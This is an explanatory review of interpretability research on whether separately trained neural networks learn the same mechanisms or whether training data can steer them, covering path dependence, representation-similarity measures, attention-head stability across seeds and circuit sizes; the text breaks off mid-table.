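# Can training data control which mechanisms a neural network learns, or do networks converge on the same ones?

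## What would it mean to control a learned mechanism, or for mechanisms to converge?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and alters them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers choose the examples and the procedure, but they usually find out only afterwards, if at all, what internal computations, or mechanisms, the network has learned. Researchers disagree about what determines these mechanisms. Some expect networks of similar design, trained on broadly similar data, to learn much the same ones. Others expect the mechanisms to depend on chance, on the order of events during training, or on particular features of the data that a developer could change on purpose. The answer matters to interpretability researchers because it determines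 whether a finding about one network carries over to another. It also matters to developers who would like to choose how a network solves a task as well as whether it solves it.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Most training uses gradient descent. Developers define a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Write *w* for the weights and *D* for the data distribution, meaning the mix of examples and how often each kind turns up. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

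*L*(*w*) = the average loss of the network with weights *w* on examples drawn from *D*.

At each step the program takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient, ∇*L*), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction: *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η is the step size. A random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Changing the seed gives a new run on the same data. A data intervention changes *D* itself, for instance by adding, removing or reweighting examples.

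No term in the formula refers to a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. The survey describes mechanisms in terms of circuits. If a network is drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is the part of the graph whose components together produce some behaviour.

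The induction head is probably the best-studied learned mechanism in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies it in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where components called attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. In the paper's example, a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and predicts the next token. A head in an early layer has already copied into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the position that records "cat" and raises the probability of the token there, "sat". The same operation then predicts "on" and the rest of the phrase. The induction head needs the earlier head to work, and the same research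 group had found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but none in models with one, which shows that architecture can rule out a mechanism altogether.

A model could also predict "sat" from a memorised table of which tokens tend to follow which in the training data. Suppose that whenever a pair of tokens recurs within a training passage, the second token is also the one that most often follows the first across the corpus. The table and the induction head then make the same prediction on every training example and incur the same loss. But on a string of random tokens repeated once, the table doesn't help predict the repetition, while the induction head completes it because its rule applies to any tokens. Olsson and colleagues use this test to formally define an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current one last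 time and makes that token more likely. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses a kind of input absent from training to distinguish rules that agree on the training data.

If mechanisms A and B give the same output on every example that *D* can produce, then *L* is the same for both, and a low loss is no evidence for one over the other. Which of the equally good mechanisms training produces depends on something other than the loss, called inductive bias. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, an online summary of an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, compares inductive bias to a prior in Bayesian statistics. The usual example is a bias towards simplicity.

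Such ties occur outside invented corpora. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of training, cites work by McCoy and colleagues (2019) on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored well on the standard tests, but some relied on crude cues in sentence structure and failed when test items broke the link between cue and answer.

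A developer who wants a network to learn B can add examples on which A and B disagree, so that the loss penalises A, but it is hard to know beforehand which disagreements will matter. The developer can instead leave A and B tied on every example and change only the frequency or order of the examples, hoping that gradient descent will then reach B more easily. This kind of control is much more contested, because A and B still have the same loss at the end of training.

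### Three levels of sameness

The claim that two networks learned "the same thing" can mean any of three things. The networks may show the same behaviour, giving matching outputs on some set of inputs. They may run the same algorithm, reaching those outputs by the same steps. Or they may share an implementation, with corresponding components carrying out those steps and the same patterns of internal activity (the same representations) encoding them. Networks that share an implementation also share an algorithm, and networks that share an algorithm behave the same way even on inputs nobody tried. But networks can match in behaviour without sharing an algorithm, as the memorised table and the induction head do on the invented corpus. They can also share an algorithm but implement it differently. For example, two models might each have an induction head, one in the fifth layer and one in the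 eighth.

Some differences in implementation are trivial. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Comparing raw weights can therefore overstate how different two networks are. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this when measuring how far otherwise identical training runs drifted apart after a tiny perturbation. It measured the distance between the two sets of weights and the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between them, both before and after reordering the neurons for the best match. It also compared the networks' internal activity. Extremely small perturbations during an initial "chaotic" phase reliably made the runs diverge, and the effect shrank quickly as training went on. None of these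 measures alone can show whether the diverged runs use different algorithms.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) shows that networks can behave alike but represent their inputs differently. Pairs of convolutional networks, a type used mostly for images, began with identical weights and learned the same tasks in opposite orders. Both members of a pair then trained on one common data distribution for up to 50,000 further updates. At the end their mean accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points, but the paper's score for lasting differences in representation was still 0.190 (95% interval 0.161 to 0.219). The evidence is modest because there were only five pairs of runs. The networks' representations also differed less in content than in form, since simple linear classifiers given enough labelled data could read an input's class from either network's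 internal activity practically equally well. The two training orders therefore produced different encodings of much the same information, which is a difference of implementation that may or may not come with a difference of algorithm.

Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction within the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. In weak universality, algorithms recur even where the representations differ, while in strong universality the representations themselves approach a common form. They find more support for the weak version. The level at which a mechanism is described can determine in advance whether networks count as having converged. Biderman and colleagues point to work by Tigges and colleagues (2024) in which the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across training and model size while the components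 involved kept changing. A claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" would then fail to replicate even though the high-level mechanism had stayed the same. Conversely, under a description as loose as "uses earlier text to predict later text", every language model would count as having converged.

The algorithm usually matters most for control because it determines what the network does on inputs outside its training data. A developer seldom has a reason to care which attention head performs a step such as copying.

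### Path dependence

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The post defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics.

If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly change how the final model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Circuits that form early persist, and they can remove the pressure to build others for the same job. Predicting which of two models training will produce therefore requires reasoning through the order in which things are learned. If path dependence is low, training runs reach the same result whatever the order. Later and better circuits may completely replace the early ones, and one can predict the outcome by comparing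 the possible final models directly, for example by their simplicity. The post mostly left open which picture is right and expressed the hope that others would run the experiments.

They also warned that "path dependence" bundles together properties that may vary separately, and that they were only guessing, without proof, that these go together. Their list has eight entries:

- Variance across runs: how much final models differ when only the seed changes.
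- Sensitivity to small changes in the setup, such as two laboratories implementing the same recipe slightly differently.
- Distinct clusters: whether the differing outcomes fall into a few discrete kinds or lie along a spectrum.
- Stability of those clusters: whether a run that has entered one stays there, and returns to it after a small push.
- Predictive power of the half-trained model for the finished one.
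- Sensitivity to early interventions, such as a few special examples injected near the start.
- Survival of circuits from early training to the end.
- A closed-form inductive bias: a rule that says which of two finished mechanisms is likelier from inspection of the mechanisms alone.

It is easy to construct cases in which these properties don't occur together. In one of the post's diagrams, a run learns feature C or feature D depending on what it learned earlier, and for a while the choice looks permanent. Then another component, E, arises in either branch and destroys whichever feature was learned. Halfway through, variance across runs is high and an early intervention seems to have worked, but by the end both the variance and the intervention's effect are gone. The post reduces the list to two questions: how well does the middle of a run predict its end, and how well does one run predict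 another with slightly different settings? Placing training on a single axis from low to high path dependence assumes that when one of these predictions is good, the other is poor. The post leaves open whether that is true. It draws conclusions about AI safety, but its distinctions apply to any trained network.

### Agreement across seeds is a different matter from resistance to the data

Variance across runs and sensitivity to intervention are the two properties on the list that people most easily confuse. One commenter on the post was ready to bet that most current architectures show "basically no path dependence", because training results replicate so well. Another disagreed and argued from a hypothetical case in which 99.9999999999999% of random starts lead to one end state. Some other end state then has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵, and nobody will ever see it by trying new seeds.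 But singling out an outcome of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection, which is just under 50 bits in this case, and a simple deliberate nudge to training can easily supply that much.

The reply included a small demonstration in which a two-layer network 500 neurons wide learned to separate points in a toy dataset. Adding an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, changed the boundary the network learned. When the penalty was applied for only the first hundred steps or so, its effect on the boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps. This is one toy problem, and the experiment changed the penalty, not the data. The figure of 1 in 10¹⁵ is also an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, the reply's logic seems right. The sceptic more or less accepted it and agreed that one could probably push a network into another end state on purpose, objecting only to calling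 that path dependence.

Suppose the architecture and training procedure are fixed, and let P(*m* | *D*) be the probability, over seeds, that training on data *D* produces mechanism *m*. For a given dataset *D*, networks converge across seeds if P(*m* | *D*) is close to 1 for some mechanism *m*. Measuring control means comparing two datasets. The effect of replacing *D* with *D*′ on a chosen mechanism B is P(B | *D*′) − P(B | *D*), and control is good when a developer can name B beforehand and find a *D*′ for which P(B | *D*′) is close to 1.

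Here is an invented example. A researcher trains 100 networks on the original data, changes the data, and trains 100 more. An OOD test sorts every network into mechanism A or mechanism B. Four of the possible results are these:

| Original data | Changed data | Agreement across seeds | Change in the share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A | 100 A | complete before and after | none |
| 100 A | 100 B | complete before and after | from 0% to 100% |
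| 50 A, 50 B | 50 A, 50 B | lacking before and after | none |
| 50 A, 50 B | 100 B | lacking before, complete after | from 50% to 100% |

Someone who thinks that architecture and broad data statistics determine the mechanism would predict that every network learns A both before and after the data change. In that case the networks converge, and this change doesn't alter which mechanism they learn. Some other change still might, so the result supports resistance only to the extent that the researcher tried a fair range of changes. B could also be more common than a hundred identical outcomes suggest. If each run had a 3% chance of learning B, a set of a hundred runs would still contain no B about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

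Suppose a hundred networks trained on one dataset with different random seeds all learn mechanism A, and networks trained on a changed dataset all learn mechanism B. Then networks trained on the same data converge perfectly, and the choice of data fully controls which mechanism they learn. The first hundred runs would look the same if changing the data had no effect, so running more seeds on a single dataset can't show that the mechanism would stay the same if the data changed.

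If the split between A and B stays even after the intervention, chance affects which mechanism a network learns and the intervention gives no control over it. A developer could still get B by training networks until one passes the test, which would take two on average, if training takes little compute and the test is reliable. The totals could also stay the same while some seeds switch from A to B and as many switch from B to A. The researcher would notice this only by reusing the same seeds and comparing the runs pair by pair. Kwok and colleagues easily made runs diverge with tiny perturbations early in training, so any change, even a meaningless one, might cause such switches. A careful design would therefore include a dummy intervention of similar size.

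In the remaining case, the networks go from an even split to all learning B, and the intervention caused this convergence. Someone who saw only the second hundred networks might conclude that networks of this kind always learn B.

Convergence and control can therefore both hold. The universality hypothesis, in its usual form, is about networks trained on similar data, so it does not rule out controlling mechanisms by changing the data. Everyone agrees that a big enough change of data changes the mechanisms; a model trained on chess games will not learn English grammar. The disagreement is about small, targeted changes to the data that leave performance on the original task intact.

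Biderman and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious goals: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening on a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. In the all-A-then-all-A case, researchers could predict the outcome very well but could not design it. Knowing that the data matter is also far from enough for design. The paper's example is an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate reported in employment statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to that target does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

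### Who holds what

The convergence view goes back to Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), who proposed that features and circuits are universal, and to Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that separately trained models approach a common representation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the induction-heads paper, commented on the 2022 post that induction heads form consistently and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, which he took as evidence against path dependence. He added that, in his experience, the timing is very sensitive to how a model encodes position. Kwok and colleagues and Mutlu give evidence for the opposing view, that early accidents and training history leave lasting differences. Biderman and colleagues emphasise the make-up of the data, citing experiments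 by Qin and colleagues (2024) in which it determined whether language models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. An intermediate view, from the comments on the post, is that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours.

Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning. He thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not, so developers could choose a process partly for that property. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also noted that two runs behaving differently on a single input are enough to show that a process is path-dependent, while ruling this out would require showing that two models with different weights are equivalent on practically every input.

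## Do separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits?

The universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, is about features and circuits. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder hypothesis about representations, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks represent inputs more and more alike as they become more capable, even if one network processes images and another text, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world behind the data.

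These hypotheses need different kinds of evidence. To test universality, researchers must find a component in one network and look for its counterpart in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) complain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely do this with the circuits they report, which leaves it unclear whether a circuit is general or specific to one training run. The Platonic hypothesis is about how a network's activity arranges inputs overall, and Huh and colleagues supported it with similarity scores. They gave pairs of language and vision models the same captioned images and found that the scores rose with the language model's ability. Much of the later argument is about what such scores measure.

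### Counting shared neighbours

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers. One can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the count of dimensions is the layer's width. Two networks may have different widths, and even when the widths are equal the axes needn't correspond, so it makes no sense to compare the lists number by number. Mutual nearest neighbours, a measure that Huh and colleagues used, compares the arrangement of the points instead. With captioned images it works like this:

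1. Take *n* captioned images. Run the images through the vision network and the captions through the language network, and record one point per item from a chosen layer of each.
2. In each network separately, find the *k* items whose points lie closest to item *i*. Call the two sets *N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*).
3. Count the items that appear in both sets, and divide by *k*.
4. Average the result over all *n* items.

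In symbols, the score is (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*. Suppose *k* is 10 and one item is a photograph of a lighthouse. If three of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision network are also among its ten nearest in the language network, the lighthouse scores 0.3. Each shared neighbour counts equally, however close it is.

Unrelated networks share some neighbours by chance. The lighthouse's *k* neighbours in the second network are then in effect a random draw from the other *n* − 1 items, so each of its neighbours in the first network has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among them. This is also the expected score. With 1,001 items and *k* = 10, unrelated networks share 1% of their neighbours on average, so a score of 0.01 is not evidence that two networks are similar.

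That baseline is small, and it depends only on numbers the researcher picks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that other measures have a worse problem. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, builds a table for each network of how similar every item is to every other item, then measures how well the two tables match. Its chance level rises with the width of the networks, because independent random features are never exactly uncorrelated in a finite sample of *n* items. Between *d* standardised features in one network and *d* in another there are *d*² correlations, each with an expected square of about 1/(*n* − 1), so their squares sum to roughly *d*²/*n*. CKA divides this sum by two terms that each grow like √*d*, which leaves a baseline of order *d*/*n*. Two wide networks will therefore score higher than two narrow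 ones even if the activity of all four is pure noise. In the comparisons behind the Platonic hypothesis, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers don't know beforehand which layers of two networks correspond, so they commonly compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Suppose each comparison had a 5% chance of passing a threshold by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the comparisons aren't independent and the real inflation is milder, but it still grows with the number of layers. More capable models also tend to be both wider and deeper, so both errors push scores in the direction the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

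### What remains after a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassigned captions to images, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the widths, the depths and the number of items alone. On each shuffle they repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. The value that only about 5% of shuffles exceed became the new zero:

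calibrated score = max( (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), 0 ).

With a threshold of 0.15, for example, an observed score of 0.32 becomes 0.17/0.85 = 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images, following the protocol of Huh and colleagues. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the image models with video models, provided the video models were large enough.

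Most of the apparent convergence in global geometry therefore came from width and depth, but the convergence in neighbourhoods did not. A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and Gröger and colleagues call their result a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks that matched in their full geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods, but the data support only the weaker claim that neighbourhoods match, which they call the Aristotelian hypothesis. They also found that networks which share neighbours don't place them at the same distances.

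This last finding raised a doubt about the contrast between local and global. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure, but it also ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two differences by building a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the items in each network by a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every item to every other. A tree on *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two trees have in common. (Unrelated trees on 1,024 items would share about two links out of 1,023.)

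On the same kind of data, again with 204 pairs of models, the trees overlapped more than chance allows in every pair, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the models. You and colleagues then made both the local and the global measure progressively stricter about distance. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log *D*ₓ − log *D*ᵧ| / τ), where *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. At τ = 0.1 a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps a weight of about 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it keeps practically nothing. The average scores, relative to the versions that ignore distance, fell like this:

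| Strictness about distance | Neighbours (local) | Spanning tree (global) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall itself proves little, since a stricter test must give lower scores. More importantly, the upward trend with model size also flattened for both measures as the test got stricter. This evidence suggests that the distinction between which items go together and how far apart they lie matters much more than scale.

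The spanning tree is less clearly a global object. The shortest link from any item always belongs to the tree, so more than half of the tree's links join some item to its nearest neighbour. The two scores were therefore bound to be related, and their correlation of 0.968 is less impressive than it looks. The tree also captures only one form of global structure, as You and colleagues themselves note.

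Models with different architectures, training data and even types of input group the same things together, and the groupings are more similar among more capable models. This finding has survived two rounds of criticism. It covers only where inputs end up in a network's activity at its best-matching layer, not the steps that put them there.

### Looking for the same attention heads

A natural way to test whether networks share components is to train one model repeatedly with different seeds and look for the same parts in each copy. Bali and colleagues did this for attention heads in small GPT-style language models. A head's behaviour on a prompt can be written as a table of how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. When copies read the same prompt, the rows and columns of their tables stand for the same tokens, so researchers can compare heads without first aligning the networks.

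To measure a head's stability, they computed the cosine similarity between its tables in one copy and those of every head in the same layer of a second copy (1 means the same pattern, 0 means no overlap). They averaged each similarity over 100 prompts, kept the best match, and then averaged that figure over all the other copies. A head with a score near 1 has a close counterpart in nearly every other copy.

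Bali and colleagues trained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, with or without the usual feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and trained with one of two optimisers. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. They trained each small configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 configuration five times.

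Heads in the first and last layers were the most stable, and heads in the middle layers the least. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in models with more layers and on longer prompts. When a head could match a head in any layer, the best match was usually still at the same depth, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

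It is hard to judge how low a score of 0.70 is without a shuffled baseline like the one for the Platonic scores. Even unrelated heads will overlap to some degree, because attention weights are never negative and heads can't attend to later tokens. Choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further, just as choosing the best pair of layers does. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another network, so some of the dip in the middle layers may reflect the variety of their heads rather than a greater role for chance.

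Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The two optimisers differ in how they apply weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so AdamW probably helps because weight decay stops these weights from growing. A routine training setting can therefore increase agreement across seeds without any change to the architecture or the data.

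The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, seemed much more stable than the heads that feed into it. That would explain how models with different heads can produce similar text. But Bali and colleagues scored the heads by cosine similarity and the stream by CKA, so the scores are on different scales, and CKA is the measure with the width problem. The finding is plausible and other evidence supports it, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

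Single neurons match far less often than heads. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small models that differ only in seed. They recorded every neuron on 5 million tokens and found its best-correlated partner in another model. From that correlation they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation the neuron achieved with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons were universal by their main criterion, an excess correlation above 0.5. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 11.3% at 0.4 and falling to 2.4% at 0.6.

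Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, a surprising claim that needs an independent check before anyone builds on it.

### The Pythia seeds

Pythia is a family of English language models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Its developers saved each model at many points in training and released additional runs of the smaller sizes with different random seeds, which makes Pythia convenient for studying how chance affects what a model learns.

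Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how language models resolve the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and some attention heads at "lamb" attend to the adjective. The researchers measured how well the distances between a model's representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related its uses were. In the 14-million-parameter model, performance on this measure rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, as two heads in layer 3 attended more to the adjective. Disabling those heads reduced performance more than disabling others in the same layer.

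They then repeated the measurements, but not the disabling, on nine more seeds. The timing hardly varied, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. By itself, this difference seems trivial, because the head appears to do the same job in either layer.

The difference between seeds may not be so trivial, because heads that look alike on one set of sentences can follow different rules. Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads in the original model still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of", which showed that it had been attending to the previous word all along. They ran this check on only one model of that size, so we don't know whether the layer-4 heads in the other seeds follow the same rule as the layer-3 heads. In the model with 410 million parameters,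 several heads found the disambiguating word even when its position or part of speech changed. The two models had learned from the same data, so size, or something that comes with size, made the more general mechanism available.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. They measured the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)), where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next token *s* in a given context. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. They averaged it over five seeds and several thousand tokens of text, for models of up to 410 million parameters.

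The gap changed in four phases. For about the first 16 steps, all models gave roughly equal probability to every token. They then drew closer together until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. From then until about step 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models' average loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the seeds became better predictors in different ways.

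Agreement also varied by word. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds made similar predictions on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. At these sizes, at least, predictions still depend on the seed even when models have a similar loss or benchmark score, which is what people usually mean when they say that retrained models behave alike. The trend with size suggests that larger models will agree more, but the largest models tested had only 410 million parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

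### Equal accuracy, circuits of different sizes

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks on running parity, a task where the network outputs after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Each network processes the sequence one bit at a time and carries information forward in six hidden units. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so their behaviour on the task was the same.

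To find which units carry the parity, the researchers swapped activity between two runs of a network. Suppose the input so far is 110 in one run (even) and 100 in the other (odd). They replace the values of a subset of the hidden units in the first run with those from the second, then run the network on the rest of the input. If its output is now what it would be after an odd number of ones, the subset carried the parity. With only six units and 512 combinations of inputs, they could compute the exact success rate of every subset. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest subset that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

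Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. Networks with indistinguishable accuracy therefore differ internally, and measurement noise doesn't explain the difference.

The count depends on the 90% threshold. If the best pair of units succeeds 89.9% of the time in one network and 90.1% in another, their circuit sizes are three and two, although the networks are nearly the same. He and colleagues observed this effect during training, when one network's circuit size dropped from four to three while its accuracy stayed at 100%, because the success rate of a set of three units had edged above 90%. Different counts also don't establish that networks use different algorithms. All 30 networks might track parity in the same way, with the information concentrated in two units in some and spread over three in others. Whether networks can learn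 different rules from one dataset is a separate question that requires tests on unfamiliar inputs.

The same method works on language models. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". He and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that share a training recipe but differ in seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer. Each of the other five needed only two, and only one pair of heads was sufficient. This result was the same across the five seeds, but when the threshold was raised to 95%, some needed two heads and others three. Among larger models, three from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient circuit had two heads in the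 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in those with 0.5 and 3 billion.

These five seed models appear to be the ones in which Nandan and colleagues found that about 6% of neurons have a counterpart. If so, the networks look very different when compared neuron by neuron, but one particular circuit is very similar in size across them. Both descriptions are accurate, but either one alone would be misleading about whether the networks converged.

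Sampling error can also create false differences between circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the result. In simulations by He and colleagues, this procedure was used to test claims that some small set of heads passes the threshold, when the best set actually fell short by half a percentage point. The procedure gave the wrong answer 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Sampling error alone may explain some of the disagreements between published circuits.

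### Are the differences only rotations?

Defenders of universality can argue that networks share one solution, expressed in different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes this case for the residual stream. Mathematically, the stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, apart from some details of normalisation. If *x* is the vector in the stream and *R* is a rotation, we can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by *R* and replace every matrix *W* that reads from it with *WR*ᵀ. A reading component then receives *WR*ᵀ*Rx* = *Wx*, exactly as before. The numbers in the stream change but the function doesn't, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same *R*.

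McCann tested this with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a network's activity by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. He trained one on the residual stream of a network trained from one random seed, then applied it to a network trained from another. It did worse than always guessing the average activity. But after he aligned the two streams with the best-fitting rotation, found from a single batch of data, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its original network. In Pythia models with 70 million parameters, it explained between 85% and 99% of the variance, depending on the site. The fitted rotations looked random. Their distance from no rotation was within 0.1% of √(2 × 512) = 32, the typical distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

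This is good evidence that much of the apparent difference between residual streams is superficial, and it is consistent with the stability Bali and colleagues found in them. The evidence comes from one independent researcher, who tested a toy transformer and nine seeds of a small Pythia model. He lists replication in models above 10 billion parameters as a test still to be done.

But rotation can't account for most of the differences described above. Rotating the stream in this way leaves a great deal untouched:

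- Attention patterns stay the same, because a head computes them from what it reads. The unstable heads in the middle layers are therefore not an effect of rotation, and neither is the head that sits in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.
- Neurons in the feed-forward layers also receive the same input as before, so rotation doesn't explain why about 94% of them lack a counterpart.
- Distances between points don't change. Both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours give the same score before and after, so the missing global convergence between vision and language models has some other cause.
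- Removing a head does the same damage as before, so circuit sizes measured in heads don't change.

McCann's own results also suggest that toy transformers trained from different seeds divide the computation differently among their components, even though they carry much the same information in their streams. He aligned the other networks to a reference network and used the reference to predict how much each component would matter in them. The predictions would be perfect if the networks differed only by a rotation and the alignment had paired the right heads. He had set a correlation of 0.99 as the standard, but the actual correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

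The recurrent networks differ slightly because each unit applies a nonlinear function separately, so a rotation would normally change what the network computes. A looser version of the reply may still hold if parity lies along a single direction in every network, and that direction happens to line up with two units in some networks and three in others. He and colleagues measured sets of units, not directions, so their result doesn't rule this out.

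### Data or architecture?

If networks converge, the cause could be shared training data or shared architecture. The cleanest way to separate the two would be to train two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds for each of the four combinations, and then compare the similarity of networks that share only the data with the similarity of networks that share only the architecture. None of the studies above used this design, so their results are only indirect evidence about the cause.

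The comparisons of vision and language models vary everything at once, including the training objective. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to shared data, scale and objectives, but their own measurements can't separate the effects of these factors. Still, the similarity that remains between models with little shared architecture suggests that some of the convergence comes from regularities in the data, since captions and images describe the same things.

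Architecture affects what networks learn even when the data stay fixed. Bali and colleagues trained their small models on the same 2 billion tokens, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Their GPT-2 small models can't be added to this comparison because they were trained on a different and larger corpus. In the Pythia family, where all models were trained on the same data, larger models developed more general heads and made more similar predictions.

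Almost no research covers the opposite case, where the architecture is the same but the data differs. The closest is He and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has a circuit of three heads, with the five later models, which have circuits of two. The comparison is weak evidence because the training recipes also differ and there is only one OpenAI model.

The case for convergence is stronger for behaviour than for mechanisms. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if language models could fit the distribution of their training text perfectly, they would all make the same predictions, whatever their architecture. Enough data and capacity should therefore make their predictions more similar. A 2025 study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, cited by Bali and colleagues, trained six seeds each of three model families with different architectures. According to its title, the phases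 of behaviour that models pass through in training were consistent across architecture, data and scale. Neither the argument nor the finding extends to mechanisms, because many mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Architecture can also rule out some mechanisms, such as induction heads in one-layer models.

### Which level of sameness each result supports

The results contradict each other much less once they are sorted by the networks they compare and the level at which they compare them.

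| Study | Networks compared | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues; You and colleagues | vision and language models | representation: which items are close together | distances between items |
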